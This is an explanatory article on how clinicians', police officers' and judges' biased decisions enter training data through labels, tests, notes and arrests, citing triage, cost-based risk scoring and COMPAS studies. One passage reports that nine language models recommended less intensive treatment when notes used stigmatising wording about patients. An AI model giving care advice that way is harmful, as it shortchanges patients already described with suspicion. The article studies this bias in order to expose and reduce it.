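# Human Bias in Training Data for Medical and Court Decisions, and Whether AI Can Copy Only the Best Practitioners

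## How past decisions become training data

Hospitals and courts record the decisions of their practitioners (doctors, nurses, judges and other professionals), and developers use those records to build software that advises practitioners on later decisions. Such software might score how urgently an emergency patient needs care, or how likely an arrested person is to return for trial. It learns its rules from the recorded decisions rather than from a programmer's instructions, and the people who made those decisions were sometimes tired, mistaken or prejudiced. This raises the questions of how their errors and prejudices get into the software, and whether it can avoid them by learning only from the best practitioners.

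Most of this software uses supervised learning. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) describe the task as predicting y given x in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, a review of algorithms in American criminal justice. Here x is the features, or what the record holds about a case, and y is the label, the answer attached to that case. A training algorithm takes many cases in which both are known, along with a rule for how heavily to penalize each kind of wrong prediction, and produces a second algorithm that predicts y for a new x. The procedure does not check whether the recorded y was right.

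### One patient and one defendant

A woman walks into the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with stomach pain. A triage nurse questions her, measures her vital signs and assigns her a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale on which 1 is the most urgent. According to the documentation for MIMIC's *triage table*, part of a research database built from the hospital's records, level 1 includes patients who are unresponsive or have no pulse, and level 2 covers high-risk situations such as new confusion or severe distress. The lower levels depend on how many resources, such as lab tests, X-rays or intravenous fluids, the patient needs. A patient with stable vital signs who needs two or more is a 3, one who needs a single resource is a 4, and one who needs none is a 5. So for this woman, the nurse is partly predicting what the doctors will order.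 One nurse might expect a blood test and a scan and assign level 3, while another might expect only the blood test and assign level 4, in which case the woman would probably wait longer.

Her visit then becomes a row of data. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) contains about 425,000 emergency stays from 2011 to 2019. Its triage table records her temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, self-reported pain, a few words on why she came, and the urgency level the nurse assigned. A linked table adds her gender, her race, how she arrived and where she went afterwards. Trained coders assign diagnoses for billing after the patient has left. In the triage table, 23,415 rows lack a temperature, 6,987 lack the urgency level, and some temperatures may be in Celsius where the column expects Fahrenheit. More importantly for anyone hoping to learn from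 the best nurses, none of the table's eleven columns identifies the nurse.

A researcher using the table has to choose which column the model should learn to predict. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), which asks language models to compare pairs of emergency patients, uses the level the nurse assigned as the "ground-truth label". This makes the nurse's opinion correct by definition, so if the nurse underrated the woman's stomach pain, a model that rates it properly is marked wrong. The study also excludes patients who left before treatment finished and rows with missing features, and keeps only each person's latest visit.

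When New York police arrest a man for a violent felony, staff of the non-profit Criminal Justice Agency interview him in a holding cell in the hours before his arraignment, the first court hearing. They combine his answers with his official criminal record to compute a score from 0 to 25 for how likely he is to attend court. The judge, the prosecution and the defence all receive the score. The judge then releases him on his own recognizance (a promise to return), orders supervised release, sets bail, or jails him until trial.

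Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025), in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, studied 251,917 pretrial release decisions from 2021 to 2023. Each row held the interview answers, the assessment score, the broad type of charge but not the specific charge, and the judge's decision. The data exclude people who declined the interview and people whom the police sent home with a ticket to attend court later. Some of the features also reflect other people's decisions, since an officer chose to make each arrest and earlier officers and judges produced any criminal history. New York state law, reproduced in Justia's *2021 New York Laws* (2021), requires annual figures on release, missed court dates and rearrest by judge as well as by court and county.

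In *CJA Release Assessment*, Hwang (2023) deposited an older file for researchers. It covers roughly one million New York arraignments from 2009 to 2015 and includes whether the defendant returned to court. A developer could use records like these to train a model to predict either what the judge did or what the defendant did, which are quite different targets.

### Noise and bias in the labels

Often neither candidate is quite the thing anyone cares about. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for it. Courts, for example, record a bench warrant when a released defendant misses a hearing, and analysts use warrants to measure failure to appear. Vera Institute of Justice's *New York Criminal Legal System Data Hub* calls this an imperfect measure, because one missed date is no sign of an attempt to flee and because the count includes people who later came back on their own. The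 triage nurse's number is a proxy as well, for how badly the patient needed care. (Some computer scientists use "proxy" for something else, an input feature that gives away a person's race or sex.)

Labels can contain two kinds of error, which call for different remedies. One is noise, which is common, varies at random between practitioners or occasions, and tends to cancel when averaged. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of New York City judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. They also cite a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. In emergency care, *Prediction of Critical Care Outcome for Adult Patients Presenting to Emergency Department* describes five-level triage scales as highly variable because they rely so heavily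 on subjective judgement.

Shared bias is an error that many practitioners make in the same direction, so averaging their decisions does not remove it. Label bias occurs when labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) lists policing that concentrates on poorer neighbourhoods and the underdiagnosis of patients who get substandard care as sources of label bias.

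To see the difference, suppose five nurses each score the urgency of two patients from 0 to 10. One patient is from group A and the other is from group B, and the correct score for both is 6.

| What the nurses do | Scores for patient A | Average | Scores for patient B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Err at random | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 |
| Err at random and score everyone 1 too low | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |
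| Err at random and score only group B 1 too low | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 |

With random error alone, individual nurses miss by up to two points, but the average is still right. When every nurse scores everyone too low, the bias affects both patients equally, so they stay level with each other. Only the last row has label bias, which more data would not fix. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of scores, so with a hundred nurses it would typically be about 0.14 points, but patient B's average would still be a full point too low.

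A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average label, so it would give B a 5. Testing it against the same records would not expose the mistake, because the true answer, 6, would appear less accurate. Measured against B's five recorded scores, a prediction of 6 has an average squared error of 3, while a prediction of 5 has an average squared error of 2.

In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) added a known bias to real admissions data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, each scored between 4 and 20, then added a random bonus averaging b points to the men's scores and subtracted a similar amount from the women's, creating an average gap of 2b. They then trained models on the application text without giving them the applicant's gender. By their formula, the models inherit about 91 percent of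 the gap because the text reveals gender almost perfectly. At the largest setting, b = 2.5, that is roughly 4.5 of the 5 points. The formula assumes that the bias depends only on group membership, which is simpler than real prejudice, but it does show that deleting the column for sex or race does little by itself to keep bias out of a model.

### Three things to train on

The most direct approach is imitation learning, which trains a model to make the decision that the recorded practitioners would have made. Their behaviour is described by a policy, usually written π(a|x), which gives the probability of taking action a in a case with features x. If nurses gave level 3 to 70 out of 100 patients who look the same on paper, and level 4 to the other 30, then π(3|x) is 0.7. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) uses π₀ for the policy that produced the records and defines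 the copy as the policy with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from it, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Minimising this divergence amounts to choosing the model under which the recorded decisions are most likely. When the records come from many practitioners, π₀ is a blend of their policies.

Triage research often uses clinicians' past decisions as training data. *ELICITED* (2026) describes one such system, KATE, which predicts the five-level severity index from health records. Srirag, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Triage to Discharge*, surveyed 46 papers on language processing in emergency care and found that some score a model by how often it disagrees with the level the clinician assigned. They also found that evaluations typically use notes that staff completed later in the visit. These notes contain information the nurse could not have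 known when the patient arrived, so the model appears more accurate than it would be in use.

A developer can instead train a model to predict what later happened to the person, which is called outcome prediction. In emergency care, *ELICITED* lists hospital admission, critical outcomes and a return within 72 hours as standard targets, and *Emergency department triage prediction of clinical outcomes using machine learning models* (Raita, Goto and colleagues, 2019) compares such models with the severity index itself. For courts, APPR's *How the PSA Works* describes the Public Safety Assessment, which uses nine factors to estimate the chance of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. This approach avoids copying the judge, but the outcomes still depend partly on human judgement, because doctors decide whom to admit and police officers decide whom to arrest. The outcomes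 also exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through, such as defendants who were released, a problem known as selective labels.

New York's release score, which predicts court attendance, shows how much the choice of target matters. Goh and colleagues found that, among people charged with violent felonies, the score recommended release on recognizance for 78 percent of Black defendants and 77 percent of white defendants. Judges granted it to 26 percent of the Black defendants and 43 percent of the white defendants recommended for it. Controlling for other factors cut the 17-point gap to 9 points. The researchers attribute the gap to judges giving extra weight to criminal history and unstable housing, which the score had already counted. They note that this need not mean overt racial bias, and that they cannot tell whether the judges looked at the score.

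Whatever the motive, a model trained on the judges' decisions will probably reproduce much of the gap. Most of it would disappear if the model were trained on court attendance instead, if the existing score is a guide. Human policy would still affect some recommendations. The New York system, for example, requires a higher score in borderline cases to recommend releasing someone charged with a violent felony, although people facing such charges are, if anything, more likely than others to return to court.

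The remaining option is to train a language model on text that practitioners wrote. Weisenthal imagines one that reads the first parts of a medical note (the patient's account, the findings, the assessment) and writes the treatment plan. Mathematically, this is still imitation, but the model learns from prose instead of table columns. Training text can also incorporate the same severity index. The *MIMIC-IV-Ext Triage Instruction Corpus* (2025) packages 9,629 cases from the Boston hospital, aligned with the index, for training language models.

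General chatbots copy a wider and odder mix of writers. Weisenthal argues that a model trained mostly on online complaints would answer a question about a drug by focusing on side effects, while one trained mostly on physiology textbooks would explain the drug's mechanism. Developers then train chatbots further on which answers users prefer, so the target is user satisfaction rather than patient health.

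### What copying a community leaves out

Weisenthal illustrates the limits of imitation with statins, which lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but can cause side effects such as muscle problems. The patient wants the policy that maximises expected utility, E[U(T, X)], where X is the patient's characteristics, T the treatment, and U how well things turn out by the patient's own standards. The imitator minimises distance from π₀, an objective that does not include U. Weisenthal then supposes a medical community in which clinicians prescribe statins based on cholesterol levels alone. A model that copies them perfectly will do the same, regardless of who went on to have a heart attack or even whether anyone's cholesterol came down.

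Collecting more of the same data would not fix this. Nobody in this community prescribes statins to 60-year-old smokers with high blood pressure and unremarkable cholesterol, so every one of these patients' records has "no statin" in the treatment column. The clinicians would make the same decisions whether statins would prevent many of these patients' heart attacks or none. The table of X and T would therefore be the same in both cases, and no learning method could determine from it whether the drug would help. Adding heart attacks to the table would show that these patients are at risk, but still not whether statins would help them, since none of them took the drug. To find out, someone would have to run a trial, or find a place where practice varies and make the strong assumption that the records capture every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients.

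Imitation can still be useful when clinicians follow good evidence, because a model that copies them reflects that evidence. Weisenthal grants that straying far from standard practice is also dangerous. One compromise is to maximise patient utility minus a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from what clinicians usually do. This still requires a measure of utility, which the copied decisions do not provide.

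The example also assumes that everyone in the community overlooks the same factors, but people in real hospitals and courthouses differ a great deal. If a few clinicians do consider smoking and blood pressure, their decisions are already in the data, mixed with everyone else's and, as in the Boston triage table, recorded without the clinician's name.

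## How biased judgement enters medical data

Biased judgement can enter hospital data through the quantity a developer chooses as the label, the tests doctors do or do not order, and the wording of doctors' notes. This can happen without any programmer being prejudiced, and in the best-known case the software did not use the patient's race.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems buy software that scores each patient's future needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products. By industry estimates, software of this type scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

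The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put anyone scoring above the 97th percentile forward for its programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia than white patients with the same scores. In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help.

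The gap arose because the manufacturer had trained the software to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year, as a proxy for need. It predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, a year of care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the cost predictions understated how sick Black patients were relative to white patients.

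Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, such as transport, time off work, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The cost label therefore reflects several other factors besides doctors' judgement, and we cannot tell from the dollar figure alone how much is due to the doctors.

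*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the model would have passed a conventional validity test despite the problem, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. The Black share of patients automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which cannot be known in advance, so better software would not necessarily achieve the same result.

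A more realistic test was to train new models on the same features but different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in its top 3 percent.

| Label | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
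| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Selecting patients by predicted chronic conditions instead of predicted total cost nearly doubled the share who were Black. These patients accounted for less of the total spending, which would matter to a health system that wanted to target its most expensive patients. But the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies, and the patients selected by each model accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs.

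The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the features or training process. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

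Healthcare Finance News printed a statement calling the study's conclusions misleading, because the cost model's score was only one of many inputs and the doctor's knowledge of the patient was the most important. But the study's data show that doctors corrected very little of the bias, though they could have corrected much of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score would have given 26.9 percent.

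KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode with Obermeyer released in June, revisits the case and discusses how far the industry has come since. Writing in November in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, Runquist (2026) warns that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, and that the federal government is narrowing its requirements.

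### Patients whom nobody tested

A count of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it still depends on doctors diagnosing those conditions. If a patient has diabetes and nobody tests for it, the record will show one condition too few. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, analysed what happens when a model learns from such records.

Developers often take their labels from test results and count untested patients as healthy. Developers of many sepsis models do this because they define sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly by laboratory results. Developers keep untested patients in the data because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for anyone else, and because tested patients may be a small minority.

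Chang and colleagues use "disparate censorship" to mean that doctors test groups at different rates. This could be reasonable if one group were at lower risk. "Undertesting" means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. Comparing overall testing rates will not always reveal undertesting, since a group with twice as much disease could be undertested even if its testing rate matched everyone else's.

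Suppose two groups are equally sick. Doctors test 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, choosing at random within each group, and the test is always right.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have the disease | 200 | 200 |
| Patients tested | 800 | 500 |
| Patients recorded as having the disease | 160 | 100 |
| Sick patients recorded as healthy | 40 | 100 |

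The true risk is 20 percent in both groups. If something in the record, such as a postcode, reveals a patient's group, a model will learn a risk of 16 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B. Both figures will appear correct when checked against the records.

Suppose the hospital uses the model to prompt a test for anyone with a predicted risk above 12 percent. Doctors now test everyone in group A and still test half of group B. The next dataset will show 200 cases in A and 100 in B, so the recorded gap will grow from 6 percentage points to 10. If doctors also skipped tests because of low scores, the gap would grow further.

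Unequal testing does not always make a model worse for one group than the other. If nothing in the record distinguished A from B, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 13 percent, which is equally too low for both groups. Chang and colleagues prove that the model would then rank patients equally well in each group, though they think real groups are rarely so alike. They also show, under idealised assumptions, that undertesting only the lower-risk group creates no gap. The concern is when doctors undertest a high-risk group. Gaps can also arise when the same symptoms mean different things in different groups, as with heart attacks in women and men.

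In this example, dropping the untested patients would fix the labels, because 20 percent of the tested patients in each group have the disease. That works only because the doctors chose whom to test at random. Real doctors test people they suspect are ill, so the tested patients are usually sicker than the rest, which is the selective labels problem again. Chang and colleagues also found unequal testing rates in MIMIC-IV, a database from the same Boston hospital as the triage table.

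### Doctors' suspicions as features

A model can also learn from a doctor's decision to order a test, even before the result comes back. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, give the example of troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged. Doctors order a troponin test when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn to associate the order itself with danger. Similarly, a blood test in the middle of the night often means that a doctor was worried. On average, patients whose white blood cell counts were normal but whose blood was drawn at an unusual time survive at lower rates than patients with abnormal counts.

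The researchers call such information "clinician-initiated" and tested how well a model could perform with little else. Using data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, they trained neural networks on the items the hospital charged for on the first day, along with demographic and admission details. For a heart attack patient, the charges might include two troponin tests, a chest X-ray, aspirin and a blood thinner. The data contained no test results or vital signs. Some patients arrived late in the evening, so their "first day" lasted less than an hour.

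They compared these networks with published models that used full electronic records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results. They measured performance by AUC, which for deaths is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Outcome | AUC from charges and admission details | AUC from full records |
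|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be relying on doctors' actions, and that a model should beat these figures before anyone uses it to guide decisions about individual patients. For deaths, though, "close" slightly overstates the similarity. An AUC of 0.89 means ranking 11 pairs of patients in 100 the wrong way round, while 0.95 means 5, so the full records more than halved the errors. The comparison was also indirect, because the full-record models came from only two hospitals and had up to 24 hours of data on each patient. Charges reflect visible illness as well as doctors' suspicions, since doctors give some drugs only to people who clearly need them. The study shows that a model could get much of its accuracy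 from doctors' actions, but it doesn't show how much any particular full-record model does.

Even an accurate model based on doctors' actions may give the doctor little useful information. Suppose she suspects a heart attack, orders troponin, and gets a normal result. She may rule out a heart attack while the model still rates the patient as high-risk because she ordered the test. If she trusts the score, she may order more tests to find out what is wrong, and those orders would become data as well. The researchers do see a use in comparing such models with ones trained directly on scans or measurements. If the model based on doctors' actions rates a patient as low-risk and the one trained on scans rates the same patient as high-risk, someone should review the case.

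A model of this kind can be unfair because it also learns from what doctors fail to suspect. Chang and colleagues cite evidence of bias in how doctors evaluate women's hearts. If nobody suspects that a woman is having a heart attack, nobody orders a troponin test, so the model's features lack an order that would have raised her score. If she is never tested, the label taken from her record also misses the heart attack, and the low score looks correct.

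### Words in the notes

Doctors also record their opinions of patients in free text. *Echoes of Biases* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) quotes an intensive-care note that describes a man as a long-time "abuser" of alcohol who has been "noncompliant" for years. Researchers use the term "stigmatising language" for wording that doubts, blames or disparages a patient. Several studies have found that clinicians use such language more about Black patients.

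Science News' *Racial bias can seep into U.S. patients’ medical notes* reported on two of the earliest studies, both from 2022. One examined more than 48,000 admission notes from a medical centre in Boston, and the other examined more than 40,000 notes from one in Chicago. According to EHRIntelligence, the Chicago study found that Black patients were 2.54 times as likely as white patients to have at least one negative description in their notes. The Boston data did not include income or other measures of social class, so the researchers could not tell how much these contributed to the difference.

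More recent studies are larger. An analysis led by Mary Catherine Beach of Johns Hopkins University covered 13 million notes that 12,027 clinicians wrote about 1.5 million patients (HealthDay, 2025). Only 0.82 percent of the notes contained terms that undermined the patient's credibility, but clinicians were more likely to use such terms about Black patients than white ones (AJMC, *Electronic Health Records Suggest Racial Bias in Assessment of Patients' Claims*, 2025). *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (Hulchafo, Scroggins and colleagues, 2025) found racial and ethnic differences in both negative and positive wording in notes about more than 18,000 patients admitted to give birth.

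Software now drafts many clinical notes from recordings of appointments. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,297 sections of such drafts with the versions clinicians signed at University of California clinics in Irvine. At least one term from a list of 251 stigmatizing terms appeared in 21.4 percent of the draft sections and 24.0 percent of the signed ones. Clinicians added a listed term to 5,453 sections and removed one from 3,307.

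These percentages are far higher than the Johns Hopkins figure mainly because the list is so broad. About a third of the matches in the drafts were the word "control", which doctors often use for blood pressure or blood sugar. The words clinicians added are more revealing. They inserted "apparently" 853 times and "refused" 109 times, and occasionally called a patient "unreliable" or a "poor historian". Some of this may be accurate, since patients do refuse treatment, but the clinicians' edits did not clean up the drafts overall.

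Wording like this can change the advice a language model gives. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, wrote fictional cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then swapped in up to 21 stigmatising phrases without changing the vital signs or laboratory results. In one case, the patient "still has 10/10 pain" in the original version and "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10 in the stigmatising version. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose among four treatment plans for each case. The researchers scored the most limited plan 0, the two intermediate plans 50 and the fullest plan 100.

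All nine models tended to choose less intensive care when the notes were stigmatising. A single stigmatising sentence shifted their choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. Expressions of doubt about the patient's symptoms had the largest effect on treatment. Changing the patient's stated race, gender or age had far less effect than changing the wording. A model could therefore pass a test that varies only the patient's race and still give Black patients worse advice, if clinicians write about them with more suspicion.

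The experiment has some weaknesses. Its scoring assumes that more intensive care is better, which is not always true. Some of the rewrites also change the facts slightly. For example, a patient who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed" becomes one who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The researchers also ran the main tests with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. When they turned reasoning up in the worst-affected models, the effect on treatment shrank but did not disappear. Asking a model to first rewrite the note in neutral language helped less.

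Huang and colleagues tested finished models on biased notes. Liu and colleagues also studied training, using MIMIC-III, an older database covering more than 60,000 intensive-care admissions at the Boston hospital. They trained a model to predict from the notes whether a patient would die in hospital. Adding a statement that the patient was Black lowered the predicted probability of death by about 16 percent, while adding that the patient was white had almost no effect. The difference nearly vanished when they removed stigmatising words from the notes. A falsely low score is dangerous if staff use it to decide who needs attention.

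They then removed the words from the training data. For models using notes from the first 24 hours, this reduced the gap in F1 between Black and white patients from 2.97 percent to 0.05 percent. F1 combines the share of deaths a model predicts with the share of its warnings that are correct. Their list of 33 terms includes some fairly neutral ones, such as "compliant" and "narcotics", so the deletions may have removed some medical information along with the prejudice, but the model's overall performance still improved.

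Unlike the triage table, MIMIC-III identifies the clinicians who treated each patient. Liu and colleagues used this to map which clinicians shared patients, and found that the best-connected ones were more likely to write stigmatising language. Deleting only those clinicians' stigmatising words reduced the model's bias more efficiently than deleting everyone's.

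## How biased judgement enters police and court data

More people contribute to a criminal record than to a medical one. Police officers decide whom to stop and arrest, prosecutors choose the charges, and judges decide whom to jail before trial and how long to jail people who are convicted. Each relies partly on what the previous person wrote down, so an arrest based on an officer's hunch can appear years later as a prior arrest in the data a model uses.

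### From the stop to the sentence

Between 2008 and 2011, New York police officers had to complete a form after every stop. It had boxes for reasons such as "furtive movements" or a "suspicious bulge", and it recorded whether the officer frisked the person (patted down their outer clothing) and found a weapon. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.2 million of these stops. Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. Only 1.7 percent of frisks turned up a weapon.

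The researchers then estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon. Among people with the same estimated risk, officers were about 15 percentage points more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic pedestrians than white ones. A conventional analysis, which adjusted for everything on the form, found a gap of only 3 to 4 points. It treated "furtive movements", which were an officer's impression, as a fact about the pedestrian that could justify a frisk. Such impressions were correlated with race and predicted weapons poorly, but a model trained to copy the officers' decisions would learn to rely on them.

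Nobody knows how many of the people officers didn't frisk were armed, so the risk estimates could be wrong. Jung and colleagues calculate that large gaps would remain even if the estimates were off by half the overall weapon rate on average.

A simpler test compares how often searches of each group find something. Gaebler and Goel (2025), in *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, applied the standard version of this test to police stops in California. The results indicated discrimination against white people in a third of the large agencies. They doubted this result and developed a stricter test, which looks for gaps between groups in both how often people are searched and how often those searches find something. The stricter test showed consistent discrimination against racial minorities across the state.

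If the officer finds an illegal knife and arrests the man, other people start adding to his record.

| Stage | Who decides | What enters the record | How a later model might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Police officer | Reasons for the stop, any frisk, any weapon found | Label for predicting who is armed, known only for people frisked |
| Arrest | Police officer | Date, place and suspected offence | Label for reoffending; count of prior arrests |
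| Charge | Prosecutor | Type and severity of offence | Feature in bail and sentencing models |
| Bail | Judge | Release, bail amount or jail | Label for imitating judges; determines whose court attendance anyone can observe |
| Plea or trial | Prosecutor and defendant, occasionally a jury | Offence of conviction | Count of prior convictions |
| Sentence | Judge | Fine, probation or time in custody | Label for recommending sentences |

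Plea bargains produce 90 to 95 percent of American convictions, according to figures that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite, so the offence on a person's record has usually been negotiated. A robber who pleads guilty to theft looks the same in a list of convictions as someone who only stole. A defendant in jail has an extra reason to accept a deal that would let him go home, so the bail decision can affect the conviction.

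Limiting discretion at one stage can shift it to another. Many states introduced sentencing guidelines to make judges more consistent, but Ludwig and Mullainathan warn that the guidelines may have given more influence to prosecutors, who choose the charges. A model that treats the charge as a fact about the crime would then learn prosecutors' preferences while appearing to follow neutral rules.

African Americans make up 13 percent of the US population, 26 percent of people arrested and 33 percent of state prisoners. Researchers cannot tell from these totals how much of the disparity comes from differences in offending and how much from decisions by police and courts. To separate the two, they would need a measure of offending that did not depend on the police.

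### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Judges and parole boards want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but the records show only whether police arrested the person again. Police miss some offenders and arrest some innocent people. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures for 2015 showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, usually by arresting someone. These percentages exclude unreported crimes.

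A low clearance rate creates label bias only if police catch a larger share of offenders in one group than in another. This is most likely for offences such as possessing drugs or carrying a weapon, which no victim reports, so arrests depend heavily on whom officers search. Research cited in *Extra-Legal Contextual Factors, Judge Demographic Characteristics, and the Sentencing of Drug Crimes* indicates that patterns of drug use do not explain why minorities are overrepresented in drug cases. The gap is probably smaller for serious violence, because a victim or witness often calls the police, although more than half of violent crimes still go uncleared. Theft probably falls in between, since victims report it but police rarely identify the thief. Records of missed court dates don't depend on police detection, because the court itself sees who turns up.

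To see what unequal policing does to a model, suppose courts release 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 300 in each group commit a new offence within two years. Police never arrest an innocent person, but they patrol group A's neighbourhood more heavily than group B's and catch twice as many offenders from group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 300 | 300 |
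| People whom police rearrest | 200 | 100 |
| Reoffenders recorded as law-abiding | 100 | 200 |

A model that can distinguish the groups will estimate the risk at 20 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B, though the true risk is 30 percent for both. Hiding the neighbourhood from the model may not help much, because prior arrests can reflect the same bias. If police have always patrolled this way, people with three past offences will average two prior arrests in group A and one in group B.

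As with undertested patients, new records would seem to confirm the model's scores, and the gap could grow if police used those scores to plan patrols. Undertested patients may miss out on care because they look healthy, but here the harm falls on people whom police watch closely, who look dangerous and may lose their freedom.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about bias in court software concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from a company then called Northpointe. It uses a questionnaire to score defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, described two people arrested in Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, had picked up a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend and dropped them when the child's mother shouted. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who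 had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for breaking into a warehouse.

Two cases are weak evidence, so the reporters also obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they matched the scores to later criminal records and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk".

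| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those not rearrested | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those rearrested | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

The second row gives the false positive rate, and the third gives the false negative rate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk rating. The reporters concluded that the software was biased against Black defendants.

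Northpointe replied that the bottom row was the right test. A higher-risk rating meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either race, a property called predictive parity. Other critics of ProPublica's analysis proposed a closely related test, calibration, under which people with the same score should have the same rearrest rate regardless of race. COMPAS roughly passes that test too. If it did not, a judge would need to know a defendant's race to estimate the chance of rearrest from a score of 7.

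Chouldechova proved that no tool could satisfy both sides when rearrest rates differ, unless it never raised a false alarm. Let p be the share of a group whom police rearrest, FPR the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, and PPV the share of higher-risk people whom police rearrest. In a group of N people, the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N people and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − p) × N. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Rearranging gives:

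FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If a tool had a PPV of 60 percent and a false negative rate of 35 percent for both races, the formula, with Broward County's rearrest rates, would give a false positive rate of 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white defendants. Making the false positive rates equal would require changing the PPV or the false negative rate for at least one group. Chouldechova suggests that letting PPV differ may be best in some cases, for example by using a different cutoff for each group.

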